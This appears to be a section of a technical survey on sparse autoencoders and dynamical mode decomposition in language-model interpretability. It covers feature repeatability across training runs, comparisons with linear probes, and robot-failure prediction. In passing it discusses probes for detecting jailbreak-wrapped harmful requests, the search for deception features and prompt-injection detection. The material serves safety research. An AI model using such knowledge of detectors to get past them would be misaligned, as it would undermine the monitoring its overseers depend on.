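No published study appears to have ablated both dynamical modes and SAE features to study the same behaviour in the same language model. Dhor and Chen fitted a map from lifted functions back to the residual stream that also works for SAE encoders. They mention that this would allow a comparison on the name-completion task, but they report no such ablation.

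The nearest experiment comes from fluid mechanics. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) worked with a network that predicts fluid flow around a cylinder, where vortices break away at regular intervals. Such a network can predict the right vortices at slightly the wrong times. They tried to shift the timing by editing the network's activations, without retraining it.

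They looked for pairs of features that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, so that the pair behaves like $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Rotating the pair by an angle $\phi$ gives $(\cos(\theta+\phi), \sin(\theta+\phi))$, which shifts the oscillation forward in time without changing its amplitude. Amplifying a feature, the usual way to steer a language model, changes the amplitude but not the timing. In their tests, amplifying features, adding constants or fixing feature values either did nothing or made the predictions much worse.

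Hu and colleagues applied the same rotation procedure in three sets of coordinates. It reduced the squared error by 26.1% with SAE features, 16.0% with principal components and 4.1% with the raw activations. The target was the network's own prediction shifted by a few frames, so the experiment measures control over timing, not accuracy against a real flow. They did not test DMD, an obvious fourth candidate because each complex pair of eigenvalues already picks out two patterns that oscillate together.

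## Repeatability across training runs, dictionary sizes and data samples

A successful intervention on an SAE feature shows that the network responds to a direction from one trained dictionary, even if no other training run would find that direction. But researchers often want to claim more, such as that the feature is one of the network's own units, or that a dictionary lists all of them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention the hope that a complete list might let us check that a model will never lie. If the list depends on the random initialization, failing to find a deception feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has none, because another dictionary might contain one.

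### Measuring agreement

SAE features have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing their features. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose run it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They count a feature as *shared* if both runs give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. A simpler method pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several features can have the same partner. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) leaves out features whose encoder and decoder directions barely agree, then reports both kinds of score. Because scoring rules vary, percentages from different papers are rarely comparable.

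A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others would have a similarity of about 0.14. But two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart, so two features counted as "shared" can differ a lot.

Researchers compare whole subspaces using *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Suppose one SAE learns the three coordinate axes of a space, and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also mutually perpendicular and of length 1. None of these has a similarity above 0.67 with any axis, so the two SAEs share no features by the 0.7 rule. But all three principal angles are zero because both sets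 of features span the same space.

For step rules, researchers can pair the eigenvalues of two fitted matrices and measure the difference within each pair. This does not compare the modes, which can differ even if the eigenvalues match.

### The same activations, a different start

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random initialization. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

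They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero, but nine runs are too few to establish where the share would end up.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Features found in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a feature with a good description may not reappear in another run.

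Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local minima of the loss function.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion was 2.2% after 5 million tokens, 16.9% after 25 million and 28.9% after 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, the share rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so a researcher who monitored only reconstruction error would stop training long before the features stabilized.

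These percentages may be too high as estimates of agreement between independent runs. The paper gives three examples of matched features, and in two of them the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely if the thousands of features were in random order, so the runs probably started from the same weights. A feature that changed little during training would then match its counterpart in the other run. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern that another group may have found it easier to match features between adjacent layers in Gemma Scope because its SAEs all used the same random seed.

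### Dictionaries of different sizes

Dictionary size is a further problem because there is no agreed correct size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members cannot be split further). The paper tests completeness and atomicity using eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features each.

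Their test of completeness, *stitching*, adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 fell below that threshold when compared with the smallest.

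One of these features responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE have a similarity of about 0.3. The smallest SAE's squared error is 0.59 higher when this feature is active than when it is inactive, while the larger SAE's is only 0.29 higher. Some features could look new because the SAEs were trained from different random seeds, rather than because one is larger. This is probably a minor factor here, because Paulo and Belrose cite earlier findings that small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 share more than 90% of their features between seeds.

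To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE* on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the larger SAEs. The meta-SAE rebuilds each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

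This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations of simpler directions. The capital-E part of the "Einstein" direction resembles the absorption of "starts with S" into the feature for "short". But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found leave much of a direction like "Einstein" unexplained. Splitting a direction into describable parts also doesn't rule out that the network uses "Einstein" as a unit. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives canonical units, and advise choosing the size that suits the task.

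### Training for stability

Several groups have tried to make SAEs more repeatable. *Aligned Training* (2026) requires the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. This links two sets of weights that could otherwise diverge, so training has fewer possible solutions. On Gemma 2 2B, aligned TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features were more similar across seeds than standard ones throughout training, and ReLU SAEs also improved.

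*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* selects stable features from SAEs that are already trained. It pools the directions from several SAEs with different seeds, removes near-duplicates, and initializes a new SAE with those that reappear most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as a standard one. This training also made some features less likely to reappear, which suggests that a few unstable directions help with reconstruction.

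Greater agreement between runs is an improvement only if the features remain accurate. An SAE with directions frozen at the same random values in every run would show perfect agreement. A dictionary with feature absorption can also recur in every run, as the mathematical results showed.

### Are different dictionaries equally valid?

A common reply to these findings is that SAEs from different runs represent the same structure in different coordinates, like the two sets of perpendicular directions in the earlier example. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, the paper counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's.

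The average was about 75%, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The difference may arise because the paper ignored encoder directions and used a different model, a different site and a smaller dictionary. The matching algorithm does not explain it, since one-to-one matching gave nearly the same result. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

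The unstable features, which hardly ever reappeared, mattered less than the stable ones. The paper removed some stable features from the reconstruction and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the larger unstable group was active more often in total, but removing it did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features were more likely to mention fragments of words, while stable features more often responded to phrases.

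These unstable features did not reappear individually, but together they occupied similar regions of activation space in every run. Their directions had an *effective rank* (roughly the number of dimensions they fill) of 59–65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for stable features. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

The overlap between regions is less striking than it sounds. 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions is more than 450, and a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside any space that large. The classifier is better evidence, because it would fail on a second SAE if the two regions overlapped only by chance.

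A region can be perfectly reproducible without every dictionary within it being equally valid. If a concept is a circle, like the days of the week, no pair of axes through it is special and the reply is right. But the same paper also trained SAEs on artificial data whose true directions were known and lay in a low-dimensional space. The SAEs found the space but missed the individual directions, and only one dictionary was correct in that case. Comparing runs cannot distinguish these two cases, so the reply supports claims about the shared region but not about a particular unstable feature.

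### Modes from different texts

DMD has no random start, so fitting it twice to the same activations gives the same modes. Repeatability tests therefore change the data. Kayal and Dashti split each exam subject's 100 questions into two halves and computed the space spanned by the leading modes of each half. For each subject, they used principal angles to compare the space from one half with all 57 spaces from the other halves. In Qwen2.5-3B, the nearest space belonged to the same subject about 97% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Across seven models, the rate was 93–100%.

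Fifty questions are enough to identify a subject, but retrieval only requires the spaces from a subject's two halves to be closer to each other than to any other subject's. If the two halves' spaces were 40 degrees apart and those of different subjects were 50 degrees apart, retrieval would still be perfect. The test also doesn't assess individual modes, and principal components might pass it equally well.

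Dhor and Chen split a model's activations into halves from different documents, fitted a lifted step rule to each half, paired the eigenvalues of the two fits and recorded the largest gap. With 32 lifting functions, the gap shrank as a power of the number of samples. The exponent was −0.506 on Qwen3-8B-Base, close to the −0.5 that their theorem predicts, and about −0.29 on GPT-2 small. Halving the gap takes about 11 times as much data at the GPT-2 small rate, compared with four times as much at the predicted rate.

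On Qwen, the exponent was −0.375 for the average gap and −0.338 for the median, so most eigenvalues converged more slowly than the largest gap did. On GPT-2 small, the exponent varied with the number of functions, from −0.504 with eight to −0.239 with 128. Dhor and Chen found no sign that correlated samples or extreme values caused the slow convergence, and suspect that GPT-2 needs more data before the predicted rate appears.

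Convergence also does not show that the lifting functions are well chosen. On GPT-2 small, random projections of the activation converged just as fast as the functions Dhor and Chen designed (−0.290 against −0.286).

The modes they selected for the name-completion task were much less repeatable. They picked the 16 modes that contributed most to the model's preference for the right name, repeated the procedure on other samples, and compared the spaces that the selected modes spanned. The median agreement was 0.290, where 1 means identical spaces. A researcher who identified these 16 modes as the task's circuit would probably identify a different circuit with new data. Modes are harder to estimate than eigenvalues, and picking the top 16 makes the selection even less repeatable because a small change in the ranking can replace one mode with another.

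Eigenvalues can also differ between separately trained copies of a network. Dhor and Chen compared three versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random initialization, using a test meant to detect whether two models have the same eigenvalues. They found a difference in all nine comparisons between copies, and even the closest pair was 4.6 times as far apart as the sampling error allowed. Copies were usually closer to each other than to models from other families. But each model had its own list of fitted functions, so the test cannot show whether the differences come from the networks or from the functions.

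### The invariance gap

Dhor and Chen argue that SAEs are unstable because their training loss ignores the next layer. If so, SAE features should be poor lifting functions. They tested this by measuring an *invariance gap*, the error of the fitted rule divided by the size of the next lifted state. Each list had 32 lifting functions, and for the SAEs these were the features that were active most often.

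| Model | Designed functions | Random projections | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.301 | 0.350 | 0.636 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.177 | 0.447 | 0.544 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.154 | 0.382 | 0.524 |

SAE features did worst in all three models. Eigenvalues fitted through them also varied more between samples in eight of the nine layers tested.

The ranking depends on whether the lists are rescaled and on which SAE features are compared. Dhor and Chen first rescaled every list so that its functions were uncorrelated and had similar variance. Without this step, the SAE on GPT-2 small scored 0.287, the best of the three lists, because most SAE features are zero most of the time and a zero is easy to predict. The comparison also uses only 32 of the 16,000 or more features in the dictionary. The SAE's gap was 2.05 times that of the designed functions when the most active features were chosen,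 and 1.70 times when random live ones were. Choosing the features with the highest variance reversed the result, giving a gap only 0.70 times as large as that of the designed functions.

Before running the comparison, Dhor and Chen predicted that SAE features would have the largest gap and designed functions the smallest, with clearly separated ranges, in at least 80% of the combinations tested. This pattern held in 49% of the 75 combinations, which they report as a failure. Any list of 32 features also leaves out nearly all of the dictionary. If a layer turns "river" into "landscape" and only "river" is on the list, the test counts an error that the full SAE might not make. The measurements therefore describe subsets of features and do not settle whether SAEs as a whole violate invariance.

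### Penalising the gap

Changing the training loss tests the explanation more directly. Dhor and Chen trained TopK SAEs with 3,072 features on GPT-2 small and added a penalty for the invariance gap. They trained three seeds at each penalty strength. The number of active features stayed at 32.

| Measure | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance gap | 0.438 | 0.333 |
| Distance between eigenvalues from two samples | 0.0170 | 0.0101 |
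| Similarity of dictionaries from different seeds | 0.526 | 0.428 |
| Variance left unexplained | 0.222 | 0.255 |
| Share of features alive | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The distance between eigenvalues fell by 41%, as the explanation predicts, but the dictionaries became less alike. A penalty ten times as strong left only 4% of the features alive. In ReLU SAEs, the distance fell by 22% although the gap did not shrink, so improving invariance may not be the only way the penalty works.

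Dead features could account for the whole fall in similarity, if the average includes them. A dead feature stays close to its random starting direction, and its best match among 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.13. If live features had a similarity of 0.645 both with and without the penalty, the averages would be

$$0.77 \times 0.645 + 0.23 \times 0.13 = 0.527,$$
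$$0.58 \times 0.645 + 0.42 \times 0.13 = 0.429,$$

almost exactly the reported values. The penalty may therefore have killed features without making the surviving ones any less repeatable. Comparing only live features would settle this. On either reading, the penalty did not make individual features more repeatable.

Researchers who claim repeatability therefore have to say what repeats, such as a single feature, the space that a group of features spans, a selected set of modes or a list of eigenvalues. They also have to say whether the seed, the dictionary size, the data or the network changed. If a safety argument rests on one SAE feature, the researcher needs to look for that feature in several independently trained dictionaries, because neither the dictionary's average score nor a stable set of eigenvalues shows that this feature repeats.

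## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

A feature that appears in only one dictionary can still be useful. If a decomposition finds the parts that a network uses, those parts should help with practical tasks such as predicting a label, detecting harmful intent or removing a spurious cue from a classifier. The usual baseline is a *linear probe*, typically a logistic regression trained on raw activations from labelled examples.

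An SAE computes its features from the activation, so it cannot add information, but it might make a concept easier to learn. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few dozen examples in many ways, most of which generalise badly. If one SAE feature already tracks the concept, training a classifier only requires finding that feature and a threshold. SAEs should therefore be most likely to help when labels are scarce, unbalanced or wrong, or when the test texts differ from the training texts.

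### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested these four settings. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They also trained classifiers on the raw activations using five methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and tried ten configurations of each. They scored every classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

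Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score for each dataset, and compared the test scores of the chosen methods with and without SAE probes among the options. This avoids favouring SAEs by trying many of them and reporting the best test score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the average test score because it sometimes scores best on the validation data by luck.

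Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAE probes in harder settings. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any value. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong or the test texts have changed, so for these cases they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better with wrong labels, and it often did worse on the eight datasets with altered test texts. In one of these datasets, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all.

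SAE probes that saw only the last token beat the last-token baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Using each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token by learning which ones to attend to. The paper describes 60 datasets, but the three percentages match counts of 1, 9 and 4 out of 46, so these changes involve only a few datasets.

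One result on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, looks better for SAEs. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels, and on those sentences a single SAE feature that responds to ungrammatical text was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But over all sentences the two were about equally accurate, so the feature must have done worse where the labels were right. Random guessing would get half of the mislabelled sentences right, and might beat a probe that had learned to reproduce the errors.

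### Harmful intent and DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in 2025 on a task closer to AI safety. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations to recognise requests with harmful intent, including requests wrapped in *jailbreaks*, texts meant to get around a model's refusals. The test set used different sources of requests and different jailbreaks from the training data, and included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

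A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of about 0.999 on this set. Single SAE features could not even fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and worked on similar prompts, but were noticeably worse on new ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Lost information was part of the problem. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than the raw probe on similar prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones.

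The baseline was already close to perfect, so the SAE probes had almost no room to beat it. The task is therefore better evidence that linear probes are good than that SAEs are useless. The DeepMind team also came to doubt their original reasoning that a probe on a few interpretable features should generalise better than a dense one. An SAE can have features for spurious cues as well, and nothing ensures that a sparse probe uses the features for the real concept instead. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

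Together with other groups' negative results on probing, steering and *unlearning* (removing a model's knowledge of a subject), this led the team to deprioritise fundamental SAE research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. They turned to comparing models with one another, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting reasoning models. They kept SAEs as one tool among several, and DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in the same year.

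### Scores that move apart

Most work on SAE designs compares SAEs with each other, usually by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, argue that this is too narrow. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. Five of these are sparse probing, automated descriptions, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The others measure absorption, unlearning of dangerous biology, and *loss recovered*, which is

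$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's average next-token loss with its own activations, $H^*$ is the loss with the SAE's reconstructions in their place, and $H_0$ is the loss with zeros in their place. Zeros raise the loss so much that high scores are easy to get. If the three losses were 2, 2.2 and 12, the score would be 0.98 even though the reconstructions raised the loss by 10%.

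Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but at typical sparsities they had the best scores on five of the eight measures. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, reconstruction and automated descriptions improved. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and spurious correlation removal got worse for most of the other designs.

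Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause. Narrow features are easy to describe and help with reconstruction, but they spread a broad concept over many dictionary entries, so removing 20 of them deletes less of the concept. Removing more features did not eliminate the pattern. Sparsity is another reason to expect disagreement, because optimizing for it encourages feature absorption.

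Some of Matryoshka's lead is now in doubt. Two of its five wins were on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, and Chanin found in 2026 that both tests are unreliable on real activations as well as synthetic ones. In versions of the tests that remove 500 features, scores on both fell as SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin also compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, with three training runs of each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the four SAEs that could be distinguished from noise with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

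The most reliable test in this audit was a version of sparse probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. With one feature per probe, two SAEs had to differ by 0.004 for the difference to exceed the noise from rerunning the test. The threshold was 0.035 for SAEBench's original version, which uses five datasets.

An SAE can rank high on SAEBench without being competitive with simpler methods. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks. On sparse probing, every SAE clearly beat a probe on the same number of raw residual stream coordinates, but single coordinates are a weak baseline.

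### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results all come from tasks in which the researcher names the concept beforehand. These include probing, unlearning and steering benchmarks such as AxBench. They argue that there are many good ways to act on a named concept, but that SAEs are more useful when the task is to find out which concept is relevant. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that it predicts which headlines people click on.

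They offer two main cases. The first is hypothesis generation, in which a researcher looks for SAE features that predict an outcome, such as engagement with a headline or the party of a speaker in Congress, and treats the descriptions of those features as hypotheses. Features learned by SAEs trained on congressional speeches included tax cuts for the wealthy and criticism of inaction by Congress. The second is Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which examined what concepts the model represents when it adds numbers or has just written the first line of a poem.

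The critics' own observations fit this distinction. Before DeepMind's final experiment, an SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts surprisingly well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed the data and doubts it would have noticed the problem using only linear probes. The linear probe that then beat the SAEs also benefited from this fix. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that a probe finds a single direction for the label it is given, while an SAE can split the same signal into several parts that can be interpreted separately.

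Using SAEs for discovery should also be compared with baselines. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a predictive SAE feature that responded mainly to full stops, which showed them that the AI texts more often ended with one. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also scored highest on punctuation. For headlines, an obvious baseline is a language model that reads the same examples and proposes hypotheses. Both methods should get the same texts and budget, and their hypotheses should be compared by how well they predict held-out data.

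Peng and colleagues' two cases also support different conclusions. A hypothesis about headlines can be correct even if the network that supplied the activations never uses the feature, so success on that task shows that SAEs are good for exploring data. Only the study of Claude provides evidence about how a network works, and that evidence comes from interventions such as replacing Texas features with California features.

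### Predicting robot failures

In an October 2026 comparison on robot control, SAE features and raw activations performed about equally well. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it 500 times on ten simulated household tasks, and it succeeded 51.6% of the time. At each step, they averaged the activations over the previous 40 steps and used logistic regression to predict whether the attempt would fail. On 95 held-out attempts, the AUC was 0.80 with raw activations and 0.81 with SAE features.

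A warning is useful only while the robot can still recover. To find out how long that was, Rogers and colleagues restored saved simulator states and ran the model four times from each, with some randomness. They placed the *point of no return* where recovery had become very unlikely, which with four runs per state means that none succeeded from then on. Before that point, the AUC was 0.71 with SAE features (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79) and 0.65 with raw activations (0.57 to 0.74).

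This may be a real advantage, but the evidence is weak. The intervals overlap heavily, and the test included only 25 failures. The SAE was also trained on activations from all 500 attempts, including the held-out ones. Its training did not use the outcomes, but it could adapt the SAE's features to the test data, which was not possible for the raw probe.

At this stage, both predictors may be detecting which task the robot is attempting more than how it is behaving. Success rates ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting a book in a caddy. Ranking all 500 attempts only by their task's success rate already gives an AUC of 0.70. This isn't directly comparable with 0.71, because it covers whole attempts and uses their own outcomes to set the rates. But the activations came from image tokens, which should make it easy to tell a stove from a bookcase. Rogers and colleagues'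 baseline ignores the task, since it always predicts the more common outcome at each step. Testing the predictors within each task would show whether they can recognise an attempt that is going wrong, rather than just a hard task.

The same concern applies to individual features. For three of the four features most closely linked to failure, the 30 attempts with the strongest activity all came from the moka-pot task, which the robot fails 88% of the time anyway. For the fourth, the top 30 attempts came from four tasks, and 29 of those attempts failed. In the cases that Rogers and colleagues inspected, this feature was active while the robot hovered almost motionless near its target. A single failure probability would not reveal this behaviour, so even here the SAE seems more useful for finding a pattern than for improving the prediction.

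### What modes would have to beat

For a dynamical method, the same kind of contest needs a different design. Put the modes side by side as the columns of a matrix $\Phi$. The strengths of the modes in an activation $x$ are $b = \Phi^{+}x$, where $\Phi^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which solves for all of them together. A linear classifier with weights $w$ on these strengths computes

$$w^\top b = w^\top \Phi^{+} x = \big((\Phi^{+})^\top w\big)^\top x,$$

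which is itself a linear probe on $x$. Plain DMD on one activation can therefore help only by restricting the probe to fewer directions, as PCA does. (SAE features escape this limit because the encoder is nonlinear, and so do lifted modes with nonlinear lifting functions.) Any larger gain has to come from how the strengths change over several steps or from the eigenvalues.

The task should therefore have a label that depends on change over time. Good candidates are detecting robot failures and detecting a prompt injection long after it occurred, as in the tests of Persistent SAEs. The baselines need access to the same steps. They should include the average activation over the window, its principal components, and a probe that learns which steps to attend to. They should also include the average size of the change between consecutive steps, which might reveal a stalled robot without any fitted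 matrix. PCA is needed because DMDIntel outperformed it only narrowly.

A fair comparison would also give every method the same layer, labelled examples, number of classifier inputs and amount of tuning. SAEs and DMD also learn from unlabelled activations, so PCA should use the same ones, and none should come from the test set. The compute needed to fit each decomposition matters too, because a linear probe needs no separate dictionary or step rule.
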